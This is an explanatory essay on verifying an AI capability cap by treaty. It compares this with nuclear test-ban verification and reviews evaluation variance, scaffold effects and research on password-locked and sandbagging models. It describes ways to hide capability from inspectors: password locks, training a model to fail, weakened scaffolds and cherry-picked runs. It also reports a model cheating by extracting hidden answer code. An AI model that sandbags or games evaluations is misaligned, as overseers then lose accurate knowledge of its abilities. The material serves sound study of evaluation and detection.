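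When the two countries began observing the limit in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre reported Soviet tests well above it. The centre's scientific panel agreed in 1977 that the formula needed a correction, but recommended one only about half as large as the seismic data suggested. According to van der Vink and Paine, the panel wanted to be fairly sure it was not underestimating Soviet tests. The smaller correction reduced the risk of missing a violation but made false accusations more likely, and from 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

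Some critics thought the correction itself was deceptive. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* complained that the Carter administration had used it to make tests that appeared to be about 300 kilotons look compliant. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, argued instead that failing to allow for geology had led to overestimates and incorrect claims of cheating. The seismic evidence favours Evernden and Marsh. With the best estimate of the correction, a few Soviet tests still came out above the 150-kiloton limit, but all were within the scatter expected from random error if the Soviet Union had complied. Van der Vink and Paine take that finding from Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which matters because they were not neutral themselves. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had sued the US government for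 Soviet test data.

Officials also misread the random error. They described their estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been as large as 300. But a real 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below, and an equal chance of measuring 600 or more. A state planning to cheat could not rely on the error to lower its measurement. Neither could an AI developer with a model slightly over the cap, provided that it could not influence the error.

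Combining independent measurements would have reduced the random error but not the geological bias. Yield estimates from two kinds of seismic wave, each accurate to a factor of two, are accurate to a factor of 1.6 when combined, and estimates from three kinds are accurate to a factor of 1.5. To remove the bias, the Americans needed the true yields of some explosions at the Soviet sites. The treaty's original protocol required each side to supply such data for two tests in each distinct testing area, but only after ratification. Some US senators held back from ratifying because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields well enough, and the data that could have reduced their doubts did not arrive until June 1988.

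### What the joint experiment measured

The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX, which requires access to the test site. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The administration claimed accuracy to within a factor of 1.3. That accuracy depended on careful placement, because a one-metre error in the distance between bomb and cable changes the estimate for a test near the limit by about 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that well-calibrated seismic methods would be about as accurate.

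In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country set off an explosion at its own test site with scientists from the other present. Van der Vink and Paine could give only press figures for the American explosion. The *Washington Post* reported that CORRTEX measured about 155 to 163 kilotons, which would put the explosion over the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS gave the Soviet seismic estimate as 140 kilotons and mocked the American "violation". US officials insisted that the yield was below the limit. The readings are consistent with their claim, since 163 is well within a factor of 1.3 of 140.

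*Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989) combined two kinds of seismic wave from the Soviet explosion on 14 September and calculated a yield of 113 kilotons. The calibration curves dated from before the test, so the method had not been adjusted to fit the answer. According to van der Vink and Paine, the US government refused to release its own yield data for this explosion, although the Soviet Union had given permission. Other scientists therefore could not check their methods against the official figure. In 1990 the Bush administration dropped the phrase "likely violation" from its annual report, and the Senate unanimously approved the treaty with new verification rules.

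From the start, an understanding attached to the treaty permitted one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, because a bomb that designers expected to yield 145 kilotons might turn out stronger, as the Nuclear Museum explains. AI developers cannot predict a model's score exactly before they train it, so a cap on scores might need a similar allowance. It would also need a rule for handling a model that exceeds the cap, since the model, unlike an exploded bomb, can still be used and copied.

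The seismic dispute is a good argument for joint trials before a treaty takes effect. Two governments could each test the same openly available model, compare scores and trace the causes of any gap while neither was accused of anything. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods later used to verify a complete nuclear test ban. He thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing.

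Daley also warns that no trial can determine how much doubt a government should accept. In 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete test ban and Washington asked for seven, but neither number came from seismologists.

### Who inspected, and with what access

*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues at Uppsala University, analysed who carried out inspections under 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements from 1959 to 2015. In two-party agreements, the parties inspected each other under 58 of 61 mechanisms. In agreements among more than two parties, they did so under 53% of mechanisms, while a body created by the treaty inspected under 26% and an existing outside organisation under 21%. A US–China treaty that followed precedent would therefore have American inspectors testing Chinese models and Chinese inspectors testing American ones,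 with no neutral agency.

States inspecting each other tended to get detailed access to particular items, such as a missile, whereas international bodies got broader access to whole areas. A re-run needs detailed access because it examines one declared model closely, while the search for undeclared models needs broad access. International bodies were also responsible for 9 of the 13 provisions for challenge verification, in which an inspection follows a suspicion, although they account for only 21% of all mechanisms. These counts of treaty provisions don't show how often inspectors caught anyone. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states tend not to call for a challenge inspection when a great power backs the suspect.

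Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, scored the 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for the intensity of their verification, using weightings they chose themselves. The US–Soviet START I treaty on long-range nuclear weapons scored highest, at 58.69, and the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores largely to political symmetry, since both superpowers had the motive and the means to demand strict checks. They expect states to accept reporting rules for AI more readily than deep access to systems. Allowing an inspector to rewrite the scaffold and retrain a copy of the weights would mean granting very deep access.

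### Where the comparison with AI fails

A nuclear operator can steal uranium, hide it or tamper with the scale, but cannot make it weigh less only during inspections. A developer can make a model score lower during inspections by password-locking it, so that it shows its full capability only when the prompt contains a password. The declared and measured scores would still agree, because both would be too low. In the IAEA's terms, this is a systematic error shared by the operator and the inspector, except that the developer has chosen its size.

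Nuclear testing is partly comparable to training a model to fail evaluations, because a state can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Daley describes how opponents of a complete test ban used this possibility to argue that no such ban could be verified. But the state would need suitable geology, a great deal of digging and a way to contain the blast, all of which might give it away. A developer needs no such construction to train a model to fail, and can use the computers it already uses for ordinary work.

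Calibration is also less useful against an opponent who can adapt. An explosion of known yield in Kazakhstan improves yield estimates for later explosions there, because the rock stays the same. Password-locked models are a rough AI equivalent, but an inspector who unlocks one has defeated only that method of hiding, and the developer can study the result and choose another method.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on what a kiloton was, even when they disagreed about how many a test had released. The meaning of a 35% score depends on the 200 tasks and the conditions under which the model attempted them. The same model might score 20% or 50% on a different list of AI research tasks, and inspectors have no true value to compare the lists against to tell which is biased. The inspector's skill also affects the score more than it affects the measured weight of a container. Andersson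 Sundén and colleagues estimate that international arms inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

Even a well-defined limit can lose its purpose. Before the 150-kiloton limit took effect in 1976, the United States tested prototypes of new warheads at roughly two to seven times that yield, and assumed that the Soviet Union had done much the same. Missiles then became more accurate, and designers got better at predicting large explosions from small ones, so both sides had less need for big tests. When the Senate approved the treaty, about 14 years after the limit took effect, inspectors could verify the limit fairly well, but it no longer restrained very much. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months, so negotiators might have to replace the 200 tasks before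 they had finished calibrating them.

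## How much results vary when the same weights are tested again

Researchers have begun to collect the kind of repeated measurements that the IAEA relies on, though their aim is to find out whether a small lead on a public ranking of models is real. They run the same model on the same tasks several times, or with several scaffolds. In these experiments, rounding and chance usually move a score by a few percentage points, but changes in test conditions have moved one by more than eighty points.

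### Why identical weights can give different answers

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In practice, the same weights and prompt often give different text from run to run even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token and the text should be identical.

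The variation starts with rounding. Chips keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240. A model does billions of such calculations for every token.

Other people's requests can change the order in which a server adds numbers, which can slightly change the results. A server saves time by processing several requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is, and its software divides up the sums differently for small batches than for large ones. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that a chip given identical work repeats the calculation exactly, even though its parallel processors finish at unpredictable moments, which many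 engineers had blamed for the variation. *LLM-42* (2026) also attributes the variation to batching and describes how the small differences pass through the model's layers until they affect the text.

Small numerical differences between set-ups change which token the model picks only when two tokens are almost equally probable. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in which a model on one set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another set-up "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two texts differed from that word on. They ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one model's accuracy on a mathematics competition with only 30 questions had a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of about 9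 percentage points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. With 32-bit numbers the variation almost disappeared.

Small differences between runs can grow larger when a model works on a long task, because each step builds on the one before. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models in two scaffolds on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs to fix. Each configuration was repeated ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. At temperature zero, pairs of runs by DeepSWE-preview typically began to differ at about the 56th token. In another model's attempts at one bug, two runs matched for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put its correction in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed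 the bug. Setting the temperature to zero delayed the first difference but did not make the total scores vary less.

### Replaying a logged run or drawing a new one

Engineers can remove this variation if they control the whole calculation. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the key operations so that the order of addition no longer depends on batch size. According to *The Unseen Variable*, the lab sent one prompt 1,000 times to a large open model at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. With the new software, all 1,000 were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the makers of SGLang, a program for running language models, built on this method. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a page by a company that sells AI coding tools, puts the loss of speed at about 34% overhead, which would be easily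 acceptable in an inspection.

However, the guarantee holds only for one combination of chip and software. Thinking Machines Lab warns that results may differ with a different version of either, and in several treaty designs the inspector uses different chips from the developer.

Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to replicating a model's output exactly and propose a fix for each. The developer would record its random seeds, the starting numbers that determine the software's random choices. Some models send text to different internal parts depending on what else is in the batch, so the inspector would replay whole batches. Converting the weights to whole numbers makes addition exact. Both sides would then use the same rules for rounding after a division and for handling numbers too large to store. Hardware errors are very rare, and repeating the calculation would catch them. Baker and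 colleagues conclude that exact replication looks feasible. But converting the weights changes the model slightly, so the developer would have to use the converted version in daily work too. Otherwise, the inspector would be testing a different model. A model working on a research task also reads files, error messages and perhaps the time of day, and the log would have to include all of them.

An exact replay would show that these weights produced the 62 passes in the developer's log. That is strong evidence for the score claim, but it doesn't establish how the model would do on another attempt. A developer could run the suite ten times and submit only the log with the lowest score. Bjarnason and colleagues found a median standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs of 500 tasks, which corresponds to about 2.4 points for 200 tasks. On that basis, the lowest of ten runs would fall about seven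 tasks below the average. A developer whose model usually passes 70 tasks could expect to find a run with about 63 passes, which an exact replay would reproduce.

A new run with new random choices would tend to return to 70. The inspector could also choose the seeds after the developer has committed to the weights. The developer then couldn't select the lowest-scoring run, and both sides could still replay the run if they disagreed about the result.

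Where exact replay is impossible, an approximate replay may be enough. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compares token probabilities between runs, which reveals differences too small to change the text. An inspector could feed the logged text to the model and check how probable each logged token was. Because the model would predict each token from the logged text, an early difference could not grow. Tiny, scattered differences would suggest rounding, and large ones would suggest different weights, though the parties would have to agree on the threshold beforehand.

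### What 62 and 70 passes show

The inspector in the invented example drew a new run and counted 70 passes against the declared 62. To judge that gap, suppose that the 200 tasks are a random sample from a much larger population of AI research tasks, and that the outcomes are independent. The standard error, the typical distance between a measured pass rate and the true one, is then

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

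where p is the pass rate and n the number of tasks. It comes to 3.3 points for the declared 31% and 3.4 points for the inspector's 35%. For the difference between them it is √(3.3² + 3.4²), or about 4.7 points. The actual difference of 4 points is smaller than that. Two honest tests would differ by at least as much about 40% of the time, so the inspector has no reason to doubt the declaration.

The re-run has confirmed the declaration, but it does not establish that the model complies. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the inspector's result is 35 + 1.645 × 3.4, or about 40.5%, which is above the cap. A model with a true pass rate of exactly 40% would pass 70 tasks or fewer in about one test out of twelve.

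Pooling the two tests into 132 passes out of 400 would be a mistake, even though it would lower the bound to a comfortable 36.9%. The second test used the same 200 tasks as the first, so it adds little information about the rest of the task population, and half of the pooled evidence would come from the party under inspection.

A treaty would need a rule for results like this one. With 200 tasks, 68 passes is the highest count that puts the upper bound below the 40% cap, and 92 is the lowest that puts the lower bound above it. Any count from 69 to 91 would be consistent with either compliance or violation. Governments would have to decide who gets the benefit of the doubt, as American officials did when they chose how far to correct their estimates of Soviet explosions. A test with more tasks would narrow the range of inconclusive scores. If a model's true rate is 35%, the test would need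 about 800 tasks to have a 90% chance of putting the upper bound below the cap.

Both assumptions behind these figures are optimistic. Test writers often produce several variations on one idea, and a model that solves one variation will probably solve the others. If the 200 tasks were really 40 groups of five, and outcomes within each group had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error would rise from 3.4 to 5.0 points and the upper bound to about 43%. Negotiators would also choose the tasks deliberately, so it is unclear what larger population they represent.

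The treaty could avoid that question by applying the cap only to these 200 tasks. The only remaining error would be the variation between runs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) separates the two kinds of variation for a version of Anthropic's Sonnet on 87 tasks. About 78% of the variance came from some tasks being harder than others, and 22% from the model doing better or worse on the same task from run to run. With the same split, the standard error in the invented example would fall to 1.6 points and the upper bound to 37.6%. The 70 passes would establish that the model is under the cap on this list of tasks, but not that it would score under 40% on AI research in general.

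The same change makes the check on the declaration stricter. Because the developer and inspector used the same tasks, task difficulty cancels out when they compare results. The standard error of the difference falls from 4.7 to about 2.2 points. Honest tests would then produce a gap of 4 points or more only about 7% of the time, so a gap that looked ordinary before is now worth asking about. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a forum discussion of another test, includes a reply that makes the same argument. It says that much of the uncertainty in each model's score comes from the choice of tasks, so differences between models that took the same test are generally significant.

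To make full use of this, the developer would have to declare the outcome of every task, not just the total. Suppose the developer's total is 62 and the inspector's is 70. If the two tests disagree on only 12 tasks, the inspector's run passed 10 of them. A split at least that favourable to the inspector's run would occur about 2% of the time if chance alone decided each disagreement. If the tests disagree on 50 tasks, the inspector's run passed 29 of them, and the probability is about 16%.

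How suspicious a gap is also depends on the model. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 tasks that involve operating a computer. It solved 42 of them every time, two in four of the five runs, and six never. A gap of eight tasks in 200 would be hard to explain by chance for a model that consistent. However, most of these tasks were easy for Astra, and a model with a pass rate near 35% may have more borderline ones. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well models make programs run faster, tested eight models three times each. The standard deviation of each model's scores ranged from 0.6 to 3.9 points. Hy4-Preview scored 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2%, so it would have exceeded a treaty cap of 40% in one run out of three. A treaty body would have to measure each model's variation by repeating the test rather than rely on one typical figure.

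Repeating the test helps much more with checking the declaration than with checking compliance. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median variation they observed, it takes about nine runs of each agent to reliably detect a 2-point difference between two agents, and 36 runs of each to detect a 1-point difference. But if the cap applies to AI research in general, averaging ten runs of the same 200 tasks would lower the standard error only from 3.4 to 3.0 points, and the upper bound would still be almost exactly 40%.

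### How much the test conditions matter

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%, from two test harnesses that differ mainly in memory. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every company's models the same simple interface, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The second harness uses OpenAI's own features, which keep the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condense the conversation when it gets long. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness at the highest reasoning setting and 99.9% in the second harness at a slightly lower one. At the highest setting, it scored 98.6% in the second harness. Within the Standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning setting.

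An inspector could not have identified the weaker tests by their cost, since the run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000 and the one that scored 17.5% cost about $38,000. Readers can also easily compare scores from different harnesses by mistake. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken the test in the Standard harness.

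OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. The official harness had deleted the private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model kept having to work out the game again. OpenAI investigated because its model had done surprisingly badly, but a developer under a cap would have had good reason to leave the settings alone.

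The scoring rule can matter as much. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated often, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours (13 to 11,400) when it excluded them, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these estimates robust.

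Suppose the model in the invented example appears to solve 85 tasks but cheats on 15 of them. Its score is 35% if cheating counts as failure, 37.8% if the inspector leaves those tasks out, and 42.5% if cheating counts as success. A developer would naturally argue for the first rule, with some justification, because copying an answer is not research. But breaking into a test environment also takes skill, and the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. METR believes the wording of prompts and instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so a developer might lower the model's score by encouraging shortcuts.

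ARC-AGI-3 may be an extreme case, since its games depend heavily on remembering what happened earlier. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The task explained 32% of the variance in outcomes, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that some scaffolds used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others, while pass rates for the same model differed by no more than 8 points. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests models on investment-banking work, also found that the scaffold had a modest effect on quality and a large one on running time.

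Other comparisons have found larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites scores of 45.9% and 55.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the same programming test in two scaffolds. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o ranged from 40.0% to 66.7% across four scaffolds. But that test had only 15 tasks, and rerunning another model in an unchanged configuration moved its score from 73.3% to 86.7%, so chance may explain part of the range. Stronger models may depend less on their scaffolds. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gives a range of 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 73.2% to 77.6% for the later Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. Astra's results show that a strong model can still score much lower in an unsuitable scaffold.

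Most of these studies compared scaffolds that engineers had built to score well, and switching between good scaffolds often changes the score by only a few points. Removing something the model relies on, such as the memory of its own reasoning, can lower the score far more, and a developer under a cap would not limit itself to good scaffolds. Even a few points can decide the outcome when a score is near the cap. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a model called Inkling scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one scaffold than in the other two. A drop of that size could turn a score of 41% or 42% into the inspector's 35%.

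Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, asked whether a longer test would solve the problem. They analysed 22 benchmarks and estimated reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the differences in score reflect only lasting differences between the things under comparison. In the nine benchmarks they studied most closely, rankings of particular model–scaffold pairs had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99. Rankings of the models themselves had a reliability of only 0.15 to 0.84. With an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a model ranking approaches

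M ÷ (M + S ÷ k)

where M is the variance due to lasting differences between models, S is the variance that arises because some scaffolds suit some models better, and k is the number of scaffolds. If S is as large as M, one scaffold can never give a reliability above 0.5, while four scaffolds can reach 0.8. In the benchmark with the lowest reliability, an unlimited number of tasks would raise it from 0.148 to just 0.153. The estimates are rough, because most of the nine benchmarks had results from only two or three scaffolds.

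A cap on scores is harder still to verify. If a poor scaffold lowers every model's score by ten points, the ranking stays the same, so the formula leaves that loss out. Under a cap, the full ten points count, because the cap applies to the score itself. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark.

### Lowering a score without changing the weights

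A developer could use these effects to make its model look less capable, and could justify each choice plausibly. For example, it might set the temperature to zero and say that this makes its results easier for inspectors to reproduce. Bjarnason and colleagues found that a temperature of zero did not make scores steadier, but it lowered DeepSWE-preview's score in one scaffold from 31.4% to 20.4%. Another model they tested showed no significant change, so a developer would first have to find out which settings lower its own model's score.

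A treaty might allow a single attempt at each task, as published tests commonly do. In one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. With a cap of 40%, the model would break the treaty if the drafters counted any success in five attempts, but comply under either of the other two measures. Counting any success in five makes most sense when the user can easily recognise a good result. For example, a researcher who wants a faster training program can run five versions and keep the fastest.

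Other choices would be harder to notice. One of the scaffolds in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* stops any command after 30 seconds, which could rule out many experiments in AI research. A strict scoring program might reject correct answers because of their format. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that its scoring code accidentally disqualified some correct answers that contained spaces or line breaks.

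These choices can each have a small effect and together bring the score under the cap. Suppose a model would pass 100 of the 200 tasks under good conditions, and the developer makes three choices that each reduce the number of passes by a tenth. The count falls to 90, then 81, then 73, for a score of 36.5%, which is under the cap. The scaffold looks only slightly outdated, and the hash of the weights still matches. Neither repeating the declared test nor adding tasks would reveal the loss.

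### Who should choose the scaffold

Negotiators could write one scaffold into the treaty and use it for every model. Scores would then be comparable across countries and years, and no developer could weaken the scaffold for its own inspection. ARC Prize keeps its Standard harness to allow such comparisons. But a common scaffold can suit a particular model very badly, as GPT-5.6 Sol's 13.3% shows. A developer could cause this deliberately by training its model to depend on features that the treaty's scaffold lacks. It would be hard to call this cheating, because the same training might make the model more useful in ordinary work.

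Requiring the developer's best scaffold would avoid that mismatch. The developer knows how it trained the model, and *From Question Answering to Task Completion* attributes a 2 to 4 point advantage in companies' self-reported scores to choices such as prompts and answer selection. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its Codex scaffold. But OpenAI could gain from a good result, while a developer under a cap could hand over a mediocre scaffold and call it the best. The treaty could instead require the scaffold that the developer uses in its products or its own research, which inspectors could check against usage records and staff interviews. A secret state project with no customers would be harder to check.

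Even an honest developer's scaffold may not be the best one for the test. METR compared Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with its own general-purpose scaffolds and found no significant difference between scaffolds in the time horizon of either Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. It noted that people mostly use the companies' scaffolds interactively. GPT-5 sometimes ended its work in Codex by offering further help, even though it was working without a user.

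An inspector who is free to build its own scaffold could undo every choice described above by restoring missing memory, lifting a time limit or allowing more attempts, but it is hard to know when to stop. When METR raised Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, the preliminary result barely changed. That is some evidence that the budget was not limiting the model, but a better scaffold might still improve the result. Building one also takes time that inspectors may not get. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, had four business days with Astra before its release, although a standard that several evaluators have adopted says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

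Giving the inspector freedom also creates a risk for honest developers. An inspector who tries ten scaffolds and reports the highest score benefits from luck, just as a developer does by reporting the lowest of ten runs. With the variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, a model whose true pass rate is 37% in every scaffold would score almost 41% in the best of ten tests. The inspector should therefore repeat the test with the winning scaffold and count only the new result. The inspector should also develop the scaffolds on other tasks, to avoid building in hints about these 200.

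A treaty could have the inspector first repeat the test in the declared scaffold to check the declaration, then use the common scaffold to compare the model with others, and finally try to beat both scores with its own scaffold. The cap would apply to the highest score the inspector could reproduce. This would make a deliberately weak scaffold much less useful to a developer, though it would not help if training had hidden the ability in the weights.

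## Experiments on capabilities that training has hidden

Researchers have used password-locked models to test how an inspector might recover an ability that a better scaffold cannot reveal. Briefly training the model further on correct examples has usually worked better than prompting it or studying its answers. But this training can raise the score of a model with no hidden abilities, so a treaty that relied on it would need a rule for how much training to allow.

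### How a password-locked model works

An experimenter locks a model by training it to copy a much weaker model's answers to ordinary questions and a strong model's answers to questions with a password attached.

The password lets the experimenter measure how much capability is hidden, which an inspector could not do. Nobody can rule out that an ordinary model scoring 35% could do better. But if a locked model scores 35% without the password and 55% with it, the experimenter knows that the lock hides at least 20 points. A method that raises the score to 45% without the password has recovered half of those 20 points.

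*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well when asked, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so. A reasonable prompt must not supply the ability itself, so it could ask the model to translate French words as a professional would, but could not include a French–English dictionary.

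### What the first experiments recovered

According to *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024), van der Weij and colleagues gave the first formal definition of sandbagging in AI in 2024. They showed that prompting or training could make a language model underperform on chosen tests while maintaining its general performance. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment from the paper that coined the term, in which the prompt told a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model gave wrong answers to questions it answered correctly under control instructions. A developer facing a cap would want this selectivity, because the model could fail research tasks and still be useful for other work.

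Greenblatt and colleagues measured how much training it takes to unlock a model without the password. They took models with about 7 billion weights, locked their performance on programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code, and multiple-choice questions, and then trained them on correct answers. For tasks with long written answers, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise.

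The examples did not have to cover everything that was locked. Training on one branch of mathematics restored performance in the others, and this often worked even when each branch had its own password. Training on a subject outside the locked set was much less effective. When the examples came from a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked model outperformed the weaker one but usually stayed well below its own score with the password, however many examples it received.

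An inspector may be able to recognise good answers even if nobody can write good examples. Greenblatt and colleagues had a locked model attempt 640 problems, trained it on the best 64 answers and repeated the cycle 50 times. This kind of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, recovered most of the hidden programming ability. It did much worse in mathematics, because the weak model that the locked one imitated almost never found a correct solution, so there were few correct answers to reward.

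All these locks came from a short round of training on a finished model, which might make them unusually easy to remove. To check, Greenblatt and colleagues also trained tiny models from scratch in the locked state. Unlocking these models still worked but required two to four times as much data. The researchers did not try to imitate a developer that works to defeat auditors, and they note that such a developer might use techniques designed to make a model resist further training.

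In 2025, Hofstätter and colleagues made their password locks harder to remove by training the model's internal activity, as well as its answers, to change when the password was missing. Taylor, Black and colleagues report in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) that further training still recovered these models' hidden abilities, but steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs, did not.

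### Looking for hidden ability with few or no examples

Tice and colleagues tried to disrupt the hiding itself. They added small random numbers to a model's weights, expecting this noise to make an honest model worse. In a sandbagging model, however, some noise might damage whatever holds the score down before it damages the ability. They tested 100 strengths of noise with five random patterns and calculated:

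improvement ratio = best score with noise ÷ score without noise

Honest models had average ratios of at most 1.14, while those of sandbagging models ranged from 1.18 to 10.3. Most of the sandbagging models had only been told to do badly, but two were password-locked. These two had ratios of 5.0 and 3.1 without the password, and about 1.0 with it.

Noise looked less promising in later tests. Taylor and colleagues found average ratios of 1.09 on tasks where a model was hiding ability and 1.04 where it was not, and noise sometimes improved locked models even after the experimenters had supplied the password. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reports that noise left accuracy at 0.0% and 0.1% on two of Hofstätter and colleagues' tougher models.

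An inspection using this method would also take a lot of computation. Five noise patterns at 100 strengths each make 500 runs, or 100,000 task attempts with the invented treaty's 200 tasks. Because the inspector keeps the best result, chance would push the score up. If 100 of the noisy copies were exactly as able as an original that scores 35%, the best of them would still score about 39%, given the 1.6-point variation between runs estimated earlier. The inspector would have to test that copy again before drawing any conclusion. A large improvement that survives the second test would be strong evidence of hidden ability, but finding no such improvement would not rule it out.

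Niyigaba and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that behave differently when it sandbags. They studied attention heads, the components that let a language model use information from earlier words, and recorded which heads' outputs rose and fell together across hundreds of questions. Heads that normally worked as a group became less closely linked when the prompt told the model to do badly. This happened in all four models and with all four methods of grouping the heads. They then switched off the heads whose links had weakened most. This raised Mistral-24B's score on a general knowledge test while sandbagging from about 24% to 53%, whereas switching off the same number of random heads left it at about 22%. Across the four models, honest performance fell by at most 1.25 points.

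Their results on password-locked models complicate the case for training on examples. Full retraining on a handful of correct answers left two models at 28% and 18%, whereas adjusting only the selected heads brought both to 52%. Starting the model's reply with a phrase that commits it to answering correctly, which changes no weights, did about as well, at 57% and 50%. The tests were all multiple-choice, and the main comparison used four examples, so retraining may have done poorly because it needs hundreds, as Greenblatt and colleagues found. The retraining results also varied widely between attempts. An inspector would therefore do well to try several methods and count the best score that holds up when the test is repeated.

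Psychologists look for scores below chance in patients who may be faking memory loss, but the same check failed to catch sandbagging by three small language models. Someone who has truly forgotten should get about half of a set of two-choice questions right by guessing, so a much lower score suggests that they know the answers and are avoiding them. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) told the models to underperform on questions with ten options, where guessing gives 10%. The lowest score across the 12 combinations of model and subject was 15.6%. One model mostly ignored the content of the questions and chose option E or F 58% of the time. When the instruction was to pick the least likely answer, scores fell as low as 2.4%, so two of the models could avoid correct answers but did not do so when told only to underperform.

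These were small models following a prompt, and a stronger model might behave differently. The method would be of little use for the invented treaty anyway. A model that guessed would almost never halve a program's running time, so the chance score is close to zero and a model's score can't fall suspiciously far below it.

### The auditing game

The UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic ran the closest experiment so far to an inspection of a dishonest developer. Taylor and colleagues published the results in December 2025. A red team of three or four people played the developer, preparing five models and choosing the tests. A blue team of similar size played the inspector. It received the weights, the scores and full transcripts, and had to work out which models were hiding ability and on which tests.

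To keep the contest fair, a sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password than without it on at least one test. An honest model could not score more than five points below the model the red team had made it from. The red team could give any model odd behaviours to confuse the blue team. The tests covered reasoning, programming, graduate-level science, noughts and crosses against a perfect player, and hacking exercises in which the model used software tools to find a hidden piece of text.

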